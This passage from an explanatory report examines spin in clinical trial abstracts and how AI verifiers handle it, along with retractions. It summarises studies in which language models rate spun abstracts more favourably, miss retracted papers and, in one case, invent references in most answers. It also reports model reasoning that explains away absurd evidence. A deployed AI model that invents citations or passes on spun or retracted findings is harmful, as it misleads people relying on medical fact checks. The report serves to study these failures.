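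If the claim is "fulvestrant is at least as effective as anastrozole", a verifier can match it almost word for word to the abstract's conclusion and return "supported". But whether the numbers support the claim depends on a margin that the abstract doesn't give. If the claim is "fulvestrant holds back breast cancer for longer than anastrozole", the verdict should be "not enough information", even though the two medians seem to support it.

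### How common it is

Surveys of spin usually have two people read each report independently, mark any passage that fits a list of forms of spin, and settle their disagreements by discussion. Like the surveys above, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) used this method for acupuncture. *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) used it for highly ranked journals in 14 fields.

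| Field | Trials counted | Part checked | With spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric dentistry, Guo and colleagues | 51 with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Abstract | 40 (78%) |
| Cardiovascular, Khan and colleagues | 93 with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Abstract | 53 (57%) |
| Acupuncture, Won and colleagues | 78 with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Abstract's conclusion | 44 (56%) |
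| Allergy and immunology, Hamdan and colleagues | 66 with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Title and abstract | 35 (53%) |
| 14 fields, Muller and colleagues | 119 with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Abstract | 31 (26%) |
| Myeloma, Singstock and colleagues | All 71 | Whole report | 25 (35%) |

Except for the myeloma survey, these rates apply only to trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, so they do not show that half of all trial abstracts contain spin. Researchers survey these trials because Boutron's definition depends on a nonsignificant primary outcome and because authors have the most reason to spin a disappointing result. Hamdan and colleagues point out that reports of successful trials can contain spin too. In myeloma, Singstock and colleagues found it in 14 of 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%) and in 9 of 46 with a significant one (20%). The other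 three trials ended early and their primary outcome could not be assessed; two of them had spin.

In the cardiovascular survey, the share of abstracts with spin depends heavily on the denominator. Khan and colleagues started with 229 suitable trials, of which 93 had a nonsignificant primary outcome. The 53 abstracts with spin are 57% of the 93 but only 23% of the 229. The true share for all 229 must be somewhat higher, because nobody checked the 136 successful trials for spin.

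A fact checker mostly needs to know how often an abstract with a favourable conclusion comes from a trial that failed on its primary outcome. The cardiovascular figures allow a rough estimate. Khan and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 45 abstracts. If all 136 successful trials also had favourable conclusions, then 45 of 181 favourable conclusions, or about one in four, came from trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome. A psychiatry survey, *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, measured something close to this directly. It found that a third of the articles that claimed a treatment was effective overstated its effectiveness in the abstract's conclusion.

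Not all of these conclusions would fool a careful reader. Khan and colleagues graded 41 spun conclusions by severity and put 30 in the lowest grade, where the authors either admitted that the primary outcome was not significant or expressed some doubt and called for more trials. Only five conclusions did none of these things. Spin seems more severe in other fields. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017), a review of 35 reports on spin, found a high level of it in the abstract conclusions of 141 out of 474 trials with nonsignificant results (30%).

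The median share of abstracts with any spin was 60.5% across the surveys of such trials in that review. Muller and colleagues found a far lower share, 26%. Their sample included only trials with an infographic, with at most four per journal, and 91% of the trials had been registered in advance. Journal prestige can't fully explain the gap, because the 57% in cardiology comes from journals such as *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Differences in judgement probably explain some of it. Khan's two readers agreed well but not perfectly on which abstract conclusions contained spin (kappa 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and readers on different teams may well agree less.

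Knowing who funded a trial is not much help in spotting spin. Neither the cardiovascular survey nor the allergy survey found that industry funding made spin more likely. In myeloma, spin was more common in trials with only nonprofit funding (8 of 12) than in those with industry or mixed funding (14 of 54). However, only 5 of the 12 nonprofit trials met their primary outcome, and the funding difference was no longer significant once Singstock and colleagues adjusted for that and other factors. A verifier would therefore gain little by trusting abstracts from publicly funded trials more.

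In non-randomised studies, researchers who survey spin look mainly for causal language, because these studies usually can't show that the treatment caused the outcome. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* reports spin of some kind in 107 of 128 abstracts (84%) and causal language in 68. In one of them, the authors wrote that a drug "increases" oxygen in the brain, based on before-and-after measurements in seven patients. A verifier can catch this from the abstract by checking the study's design before accepting a causal verb.

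### Main texts contain spin too

Authors tend to interpret their results the same way in the abstract and the paper. Khan and colleagues found spin in 62 of 93 main texts (67%), slightly more than in the abstracts. Muller and colleagues found it in 31 of 119 full texts, the same number as in the abstracts. In the tinnitus survey, the abstract's conclusion was stronger than the paper's in only 11 of 87 articles.

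A verifier that opens the full paper and quotes its concluding paragraph will therefore often find the abstract's overstatement repeated there, as with Study 329. The full text is still useful because it usually contains the result the authors play down. Khan and colleagues could identify spin only because they had first established each trial's primary outcome and whether it was significant.

### Spin that readers can detect and spin that they can't

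The fulvestrant abstract contains the evidence against the authors' interpretation, a few sentences above the conclusion. A reader who knows what a hazard ratio of 0.92 with a p-value of 0.43 means doesn't need to open the paper to reject the claim that fulvestrant is better. Such a reader can also use the abstract alone to reject most claims based on a "trend", and claims of equivalence when the abstract includes a confidence interval.

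Even a careful reader cannot recover the primary result from an abstract that omits it. Chiu and colleagues describe a survey of 43 wound care trials that had no clearly identified primary outcome. In 32 of the papers, the main text included at least one nonsignificant result, but only 12 of the abstracts did. So at least 20 abstracts omitted all the nonsignificant results in their papers, and would read as if everything in the trial had worked.

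Sometimes the abstract includes the primary result but doesn't identify it as primary. Guo and colleagues assessed all 182 abstracts in their sample of paediatric dentistry trials for completeness. Of these, 10 clearly defined the primary outcome, and only 4 of the 182 gave its result for each group along with the size and precision of the effect. Paediatric dentistry may be an extreme case, and many of the trials were small, but an abstract-only verifier in that field could almost never do the check that exposes the fulvestrant conclusion.

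### Does spin change what doctors believe?

Boutron and colleagues tested this in SPIIN, a randomised trial reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which no primary outcome was significant and the authors had overstated the benefit. For each, they wrote a version without spin, within 25 words of the original's length, and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". The fulvestrant abstract was one of the 30. Yun and colleagues have since given the same pairs to language models.

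The readers were 300 clinicians with research experience, some of whom had published trials. Each read one abstract, and half got a version with spin. They rated how likely treatment A was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference of 0.71 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Its confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice as large. The clinicians who read spin also rated the trials as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full paper, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

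*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, a later trial by Shinohara and colleagues, did not find the effect. It analysed ratings from 567 primary care doctors in Japan, using the five psychiatry abstracts mentioned above. The average rating of the treatment's benefit was 4.10 with an overstated conclusion and 4.18 without. The confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.3 points. Doctors who read the overstated conclusions also judged them less valid, by about one point out of ten.

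Shinohara and colleagues tested something narrower than SPIIN did. They changed only the conclusion and made sure that both versions identified the primary outcome and gave its result, whereas SPIIN's originals could omit the primary outcome or report it incompletely. More than 60% of the Japanese doctors said they had relied mainly on the results section, which in this experiment always contained what they needed. The doctors may also have been unusually keen readers of research, since only 11% of those invited visited the study's website.

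Spin can still mislead some readers when the abstract includes the numbers. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, invented a trial of two back pain drugs and showed each of 297 people, four-fifths of them students, one of four versions of its abstract. In two versions, the primary outcome narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Without spin, the median reader flatly disagreed that the new drug was better than its rival (1 out of 7). With spin, the median rating was 6, although the p-value and confidence interval were the same. When the result was significant (p = 0.04), the median was 7 with or without spin.

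The jump from 1 to 6 probably exaggerates the effect of spin in real abstracts. The experiment used a single abstract with several kinds of spin, including a title presenting the drug as a success. The unspun version repeated that there was no statistically significant difference, and its readers seem to have taken this as proof that the drugs were equally good, although the estimate favoured Naranex and the interval only just included zero. Both groups of readers apparently relied more on the wording than on the numbers.

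## Do language models accept spun abstracts?

Spin swayed language models more than it swayed the clinicians in the SPIIN trial, at least in tests of models from 2024 or earlier. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from that trial and asked them the questions the clinicians had answered. All 22 rated treatments as more beneficial when the abstract contained spin.

### The same abstracts, rated by models and clinicians

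Seven of the models were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight were general-purpose models with freely downloadable weights, and the other seven had extra training on medical text. Each prompt contained one abstract and asked for the same 0-to-10 rating of benefit that the clinicians had given. The models had to answer with only a number. Every model rated both versions of each abstract, so the effect of spin is the average difference between the two ratings.

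Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. The effect ranged from 1.24 points in BioMedGPT to 6.05 in AlpaCare, both small medical models. Medical training doesn't seem to reduce the effect, which averaged 3.41 points in the medical models and 3.09 in the commercial ones.

The clinicians had rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous (by 0.59 points) and less important (by 0.38). The models rated the same trials as slightly more rigorous (by 0.28) and clearly more important (by 1.26).

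Part of the 3.38-point difference reflects facts rather than wording, because Boutron's team sometimes added results missing from the original abstracts. One pair describes a trial of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. In the passages that Yun and colleagues quote, the original abstract reports that the addition found more precancerous changes among women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% against 11.4%). The rewritten version gives the result for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%), which is not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the original and 3 for the rewritten version. A reader who sees only the subgroup result has more reason to expect a benefit, so wording alone does not explain the difference. Either way, a fact checker's verdict based on the original abstract would be wrong about the trial.

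Yun and colleagues later added 150 abstracts from trials in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, and had GPT-4o write the versions without spin. In this set, the average effect of spin on rated benefit was 1.99 points. They attribute the smaller gap to having a model rewrite the abstracts. If GPT-4o worked from the abstract alone, as their description suggests, it could not have added missing results, which would also shrink the gap. No clinicians rated these abstracts.

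### Detecting spin is not the same as resisting it

In a separate test, the models read a one-sentence definition of spin and said whether each abstract contained any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, classifying 58 of the 60 abstracts correctly (97%). The average was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the weakest models gave the same answer for nearly every abstract.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B could both detect spin but still rated the spun abstracts higher than their counterparts. The difference was 2.50 points for Claude and 4.40 points for Llama, which detected spin with 83% accuracy. BioMedGPT could not detect spin at all and showed the smallest difference, but its figure is less reliable because it sometimes failed to produce a valid rating.

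The most likely explanation is that the two prompts set different tasks. To detect spin, a model has to compare the authors' wording with their results. The rating prompt doesn't mention spin, and a model can answer it from the authors' conclusion alone. A verifier's task is usually closer to rating, because it has to judge whether an abstract supports a claim, not whether the abstract reports the trial fairly. A good score on spin detection is therefore weak evidence that a verifier won't be misled by spin.

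*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap in a different task. In 14 selected clinical comparisons, medical verifiers gave too much weight to several papers from one trial, even when they could recognise that the papers shared a source.

A spin detector can still be useful as a separate step. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its forms. On the SPIIN abstracts, each scored four times, the model caught every case of spin and wrongly flagged 9% of the versions without it. It also flagged 296 (45%) of 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals.

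If the 9% false alarm rate holds in psychiatry, the true share is about 39%. The false alarm rate could well be higher there. Every abstract in the SPIIN set comes from a trial that failed on its primary outcome, so the test is weak evidence of how often the model would flag an honest report of a successful trial.

Other detectors break the task into smaller comparisons. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) examines outcome switching, in which authors quietly replace or reorder a trial's outcomes when they report it. To detect this, a program has to recognise that "glycaemic control" covers a primary outcome of "log HbA1c" (a blood sugar measure), but that "pain" does not cover "pain severity and knee range of motion".

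Three small open models, voting on each of 2,496 pairs of outcomes, were right 90% of the time. Always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time, because most pairs did not match. The vote's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, was 0.78. Older, smaller models that other researchers had trained for the task scored 0.87 to 0.90, though on a set that still contained duplicates. The method also requires another program to extract both outcomes first, and an abstract may not identify the primary one.

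### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the rating prompt. The first added a correct statement of whether the abstract contained spin. The second added the model's own answer from the detection test. The third had the model decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply. All three included an instruction to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin.

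The table gives the effect of spin on rated benefit, in points, for seven of the models and for the average of all 22.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Original prompt | Correct label | Own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 85% | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
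| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 2.93 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| BioMedGPT | 50% | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Average of all 22 | 67% | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

When the models detected spin before rating, the average fell to 1.14, not far above the clinicians' 0.71. This is also the most practical of the three approaches, because a verifier in actual use isn't given the correct label.

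Oddly, this prompt worked better than the correct labels, even though the models' own detection of spin was often wrong. Llama 2 13B could barely detect spin, yet the effect fell from 2.93 points to 0.10. The models may simply have become more sceptical of everything. A small difference between two ratings doesn't mean either is right, since a model that gave every treatment a 2 would have a difference of zero. In the colposcopy example, the prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun abstract from 7 to 4, but also lowered its rating of the honest one from 3 to 2.

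General scepticism has no downside in this experiment, because none of the trials met a primary outcome. In a working fact checker, it could lead the model to reject claims about drugs that work. Testing this would require running the same prompts on honest abstracts of successful trials.

The prompts also worked less well on the 150 abstracts outside cancer. Correct labels cut the effect from 1.99 points to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it almost unchanged at 2.00. The models' average accuracy in detecting spin was only 60% on these abstracts, so many of their labels were wrong. Having the models detect spin and then rate helped somewhat, but less than it had with the cancer abstracts.

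### Spin survives in summaries

Yun and colleagues also had each of the 22 models explain the cancer abstracts in language a fifth grader could understand. Other models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were 2.47 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, and GPT-4o Mini's were 3.59 points higher. Both differences were almost the same as when these models read the abstracts themselves, so the summaries kept nearly all of the spin.

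One abstract comes from a trial in children with leukaemia. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that treatment A "wasn't better than the regular medicine" when given a version of the abstract without spin. When given the original, which had spin, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but added that girls did better than boys and that using the treatment "was a good thing for survival".

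Models rated the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how the summaries would affect lay readers. But some verifiers have one model summarise the evidence before another judges it, and a plain summary usually drops the p-values and confidence intervals. The second model would then have the authors' interpretation without the numbers needed to check it.

### Verdicts from conclusions and from whole abstracts

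Language models answer more accurately when the question is narrower. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Windisch (2026) asked models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The trials came from seven leading journals, and each compared two groups on one primary outcome. Two people had read the abstracts, checking the full paper or protocol where an abstract was unclear, and found that 146 trials had met their primary outcome and 104 had not.

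The models received either the abstract's conclusion alone or progressively more of the abstract. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the three models, was right for 92% of trials from the conclusion alone. Adding the methods section, where authors usually name the primary outcome, raised this to 95%, and adding the results raised it to 97%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87% with the conclusion alone to 93% with the title and whole abstract.

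Windisch then looked at ten failed trials that o1 had classified as successes when given only the conclusion, but correctly as failures when given the whole abstract. Six of the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed the primary outcome with better secondary ones without saying which was which. The remaining two named the better treatment correctly and without spin, but o1 assumed that this was the treatment under test when it was the comparison.

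These errors matter for verifiers that keep only the sentences most similar to a claim. The most similar sentence will often be the conclusion, so the model may have only the conclusion to judge from, as o1 did. Giving it the whole abstract adds a few hundred tokens and would have corrected all ten errors.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. In one, it rated spun abstracts 3.13 points higher, and in the other, it correctly identified whether trials had succeeded 93% of the time. The samples differ, since Boutron's team had selected abstracts for their spin and Windisch sampled trials at random, but the wording of the question probably also explains part of the contrast. A model can often find a definite answer to "Did the trial meet its primary outcome?" in the results, while "Would this treatment benefit patients?" encourages it to adopt the authors' opinion. A verifier could ask the first question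 before it judges any claim that a treatment works.

### Models follow the text even when it is wrong

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) used the same 250 trials to test whether models base their answers on the abstract or on prior knowledge of the trial. It tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5), which were right about the primary outcome for 96% to 97% of trials when given the real titles and abstracts.

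Windisch then reversed the primary result in each trial's abstract, from success to failure or vice versa, with as few edits as possible. The models' answers matched the altered abstracts 96% to 99% of the time. Adding the real paper's DOI, the permanent code that identifies it, made little difference (95% to 99%). Given only the DOI, the models were right for 63% to 67% of trials, while always answering "success" would have been right for 58%.

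This is good grounding, meaning that the answer depends on the document rather than on what the model learned in training. Fact checkers need grounding because models recall many trials poorly and cannot recall any published after their training. But a well-grounded model will also repeat an abstract's mistakes.

The prompt in this test told the models to answer only "positive" or "negative", so they could not have objected if they had noticed something. The same caution applies to *MedMeta*, in which Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the underlying studies. When the researchers negated the factual claims in all those abstracts, the models' scores for agreement with the real conclusions fell from between 2.5 and 3.2 out of 5 to about 1. Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability, but any model that follows its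 sources would produce the same result when every source is false.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 clinical questions with the trials that answer them and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. They asked nine models whether the treatment's result was higher, lower or no different, and let them answer "uncertain". Without the trials, the models often chose "uncertain" for the absurd treatments. With the trials in the prompt, they mostly answered as they had for the real treatments.

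Some of the models' reasoning identified a problem and then explained it away. One model's reasoning suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. A prompt that urged scepticism helped only a little. With that prompt, each model still answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the replacements than for the real treatments.

Spin is harder to notice than an absurdity such as a SIM card in a clinical trial. If a model accepts evidence that contradicts common sense, its general medical knowledge is unlikely to help it recognize that an abstract is too optimistic.

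### What about verdicts, and current models?

Yun and colleagues measured ratings of benefit, but a verifier has to choose a label. A rise in the rating from 3 to 7 could easily turn "refuted" or "not enough information" into "supported", while a rise from 1 to 3 might change nothing, so their results don't show what share of verdicts spin would change. Measuring that would require an experiment in which models check specific claims, such as "treatment A delays progression", against the same pairs of abstracts.

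The main sample is also small and limited to cancer, and its abstracts omit the drugs' names. A real verifier gets the names and may have learned in training that a drug later failed, although the DOI test suggests that such knowledge is patchy.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the paired test with models released in 2026. Newer models may well do better because they usually reason before they answer, which is closer to detecting spin and then rating than to giving a number at once. The models in Windisch's later study were also very good at finding the primary result. But wording still affects AI judgements outside medicine. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of more than 500 preprints in which changing only the presentation raised AI reviewers' scores. Current models are probably less easily swayed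 when the primary result is in the abstract, but nobody has shown by how much.

### When the primary result is missing

A prompt can change how a model uses an abstract, but it can't supply information the abstract leaves out. For the fulvestrant abstract, telling the model to find the primary outcome and its result before judging the claim could expose the overstatement.

In the colposcopy example, the same prompt would return only the subgroup result. GPT-4o Mini's rating became more cautious, falling from 7 to 4, but the information needed to show that the trial had found no significant difference among all the women would have had to come from another source, such as the full paper.

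Ha and colleagues expected abstracts to lack some of the information needed for their benchmark, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each meta-analysis's conclusion could reasonably follow from the abstracts of its underlying studies. Only 187 of 1,463 passed. That share is a rough guide at best, because the cutoff was strict and a model did the judging.

A prompt can still help by instructing the verifier to return "not enough information" whenever it can't identify the primary outcome and its result. This would prevent some false "supported" verdicts, but it would also leave many claims undecided in fields where abstracts are poor. In paediatric dentistry, the verifier would return "not enough information" for nearly every trial.

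## Do fact checkers notice retractions and corrections?

AI tools have missed many retractions in the tests published so far. A retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, should be easier to catch than spin, because the notice is often free to read and a program can look it up. But the notice is published separately, and the retracted paper's abstract may stay unchanged. A verifier with abstract-only access can then cite a withdrawn trial without seeing any sign that it was retracted.

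### How news of a retraction travels

After a journal publishes a retraction notice, PubMed indexes the notice as a separate record and links it to the paper's record. According to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, the paper's record also gets the publication type "Retracted Publication" and a line that begins "Retraction in". The PubMed website shows a large red warning at the top of the paper's record.

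PubMed labels retracted papers more reliably than most databases. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* checked 150 retracted papers in six databases. PubMed labelled all 150 as retracted and linked 147 to their retraction notices. Scopus labelled 73 of the 146 it held, Web of Science labelled 82 of 138, and the nursing database CINAHL labelled none of 23.

Programs can also learn of a retraction through Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers. Publishers can report retractions to Crossref, but for many papers they haven't. In September 2023 Crossref therefore bought the database of the news site Retraction Watch and made it free to download. Retraction Watch updates the file every working day, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation. Each row has space for the retracted paper's DOI and PubMed ID, the date of the retraction and the reasons for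 it. Retraction Watch checks every entry by hand. Programs can also find these retractions by querying Crossref's records.

### Where the notice gets lost

A fact checker can easily miss a retraction if it fetches only a paper's title and abstract. Glama, a directory of tools that language models can call, lists a PubMed search tool that returns each paper's ID, title, authors, abstract, journal, date and web address, but not its publication type, so the label "Retracted Publication" never reaches the model. Another tool listed on Glama returns linked notices and puts a warning directly under the title of a retracted paper. Two fact checkers that both search PubMed can therefore differ in whether they receive notice of a retraction.

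Some publishers add the word "RETRACTED" to a retracted paper's title, and then even the simpler tool passes the warning on. When the librarian Aaron Tay tested Undermind, an AI research assistant, it mentioned the retraction of one paper but not of another. Tay traced the difference to whether the title in Undermind's data contained "RETRACTED" (Tay, *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*).

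Other tools search a stored copy of the literature, which may be older than a paper's retraction. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center tested three research tools on a study of tamoxifen and brain metastases that its journal had retracted in May 2025. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that SciSpace offered the original PDF without marking it as retracted. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." They suspect that SciSpace had saved the file before the retraction. Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which did. Elicit's summary had no warning, although "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the text it was based on.

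Fetching the full text is a poor safeguard against retractions. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found that more than 20% of the full texts on publishers' own websites had no retraction mark. A preprint on another site is even less likely to have one. Even when a paper is marked, a model may not mention the retraction. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages to ChatGPT and Gemini, and both summarised it without a warning.

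Retracted results also remain in later papers that cite them. *Continued use of retracted papers* found that 94.6% of the citations made after a retraction did not mention it. A verifier that finds one of these later papers will see no retraction label, because that paper has not itself been retracted, and an abstract rarely names its sources. Some library software marks papers that cite retracted work, but Third Iron's *About Article Retractions* cautions that the mark doesn't mean anything is wrong with the citing paper, which may have mentioned the retracted work only in passing. The mark matters much more for a meta-analysis that pooled a retracted trial, because removing the trial may change the pooled result.

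### What models remember

A verifier might still avoid relying on retracted papers if its language model had learned from its training data which papers were retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by giving three open models that could not search the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asking whether each paper had been retracted. The test was meant to be easy, because the papers had attracted a lot of attention online and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

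GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered "no" for 82% of the 161 retracted papers, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%. Between them, the three models recognised only 36. They often explained a "no" by citing the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract, so they seem to have scanned the text without drawing on what they had learned in training. The reasons they gave for correct "yes" answers were often wrong.

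False alarms were very rare. Given the titles and abstracts of ordinary papers from eight journals, the models wrongly reported a retraction 28 times and answered correctly about 48,800 times. But retractions are rare too, at fewer than one in 1,000 published articles, though the rate was rising (MPR News, 2018). If a verifier with GPT OSS's detection rate of 18% and the average false alarm rate read 1,000 papers, one of them retracted, it would flag an average of 0.18 retracted papers and 0.57 valid ones, so only about one flag in four would be right.

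Chatbots are more likely to mistake a valid paper for a retracted one when its author has many retractions. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, 50 of his valid papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they were partly guessing from his reputation.

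In both experiments the researchers asked about retractions directly, but a fact checker's prompt usually doesn't include that question. An earlier study by Thelwall's team had ChatGPT rate the quality of 217 retracted or disputed papers from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a serious concern. The team then asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true. ChatGPT answered that they were true, partly true or consistent with other research almost two-thirds of the time, and called them false 1% of the time. Some of the claims may well be true, but a user would have had no warning that they came from retracted papers.

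### Tests of tools that search

A model that searches can find a retraction notice even if it can't recall it from training, so Thelwall's 82% to 88% doesn't apply to search-augmented verifiers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. They asked five questions for each paper. Two were general requests for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles on it, and the other three asked for a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. They marked vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

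| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers cited without warning in topic overviews (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are designed for research, and none handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on stored databases that don't update often enough. The sample is too small to rank the others, because ChatGPT 5's score of 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%.

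The topic overviews are closest to fact checking, which starts from a claim and not from a suspect paper. But a tool could also do well on the overviews by failing to find the retracted paper, so Copilot's low figure doesn't prove that it recognised retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues collected the answers between June and September 2025, and newer or paid versions may do better.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and in August it cited only 5. Labenbacher and colleagues used the July version of Consensus, so their result may predate the change.

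General chatbots sometimes flag retractions without being asked. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers into questions such as "Which study concludes that...?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and flagged the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three called any of 20 valid papers retracted.

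Tay's tests help explain why the same tool can catch one retraction and miss another. They covered only two papers, one whose retraction was widely discussed and one that its journal had withdrawn quietly. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web, found both retractions. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the widely discussed one but missed the other, perhaps because its warning about the first came from criticism in other papers. Scite's AI assistant summarised the paper with the widely discussed retraction without a warning, even though Scite's ordinary search page labelled it as retracted.

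### PREDIMED: retracted and republished

PREDIMED was a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet in 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease. Participants ate a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil, the same diet with extra nuts, or a control diet based on advice to eat less fat. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the main results in 2013, and other works cited them 3,364 times in the next five years, according to Agarwal and Ioannidis.

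In 2017 the anaesthetist John Carlisle published a statistical check of more than 5,000 trials, looking for groups that seemed unlikely to result from proper randomisation. He flagged PREDIMED, among others. Its investigators then audited the trial and found that about 14% of the participants had not been randomised. When couples joined together, for example, both got the same diet, and at one site the lead investigator had assigned a whole village to one diet. In June 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a new version the same day.

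The table compares the abstract of *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet* (2013) with that of its replacement, which Estruch, Ros and colleagues (2018) published under a slightly longer title.

| | 2013 abstract | 2018 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| How participants got their diet | "randomly assigned" | "assigned", with a list of the failures in randomisation |
| Hazard ratio, olive oil against control | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.92) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.91) |
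| Hazard ratio, nuts against control | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.96) | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Conclusion | The diet "reduced the incidence of major cardiovascular events" | Incidence "was lower among those assigned to" the diet |

The results hardly changed, but the investigators dropped the causal claim. If some participants were not randomised, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how the people in that village lived. The new analysis adjusted for this. The investigators also repeated it without 1,588 participants whose assignment was known or suspected to have broken the rules, and got similar results.

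Sources disagree about how much this weakens the trial. *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication* (2018), from Harvard's Nutrition Source, calls the overall conclusion "largely unchanged". Hilda Bastian, in *What does the PREDIMED trial retraction and reboot mean* (2018), rejects the suggestion that the retraction might make no difference to the evidence. A spokeswoman for the journal told MPR News that the evidence was still strong, but not as strong as evidence from a flawlessly randomised trial.

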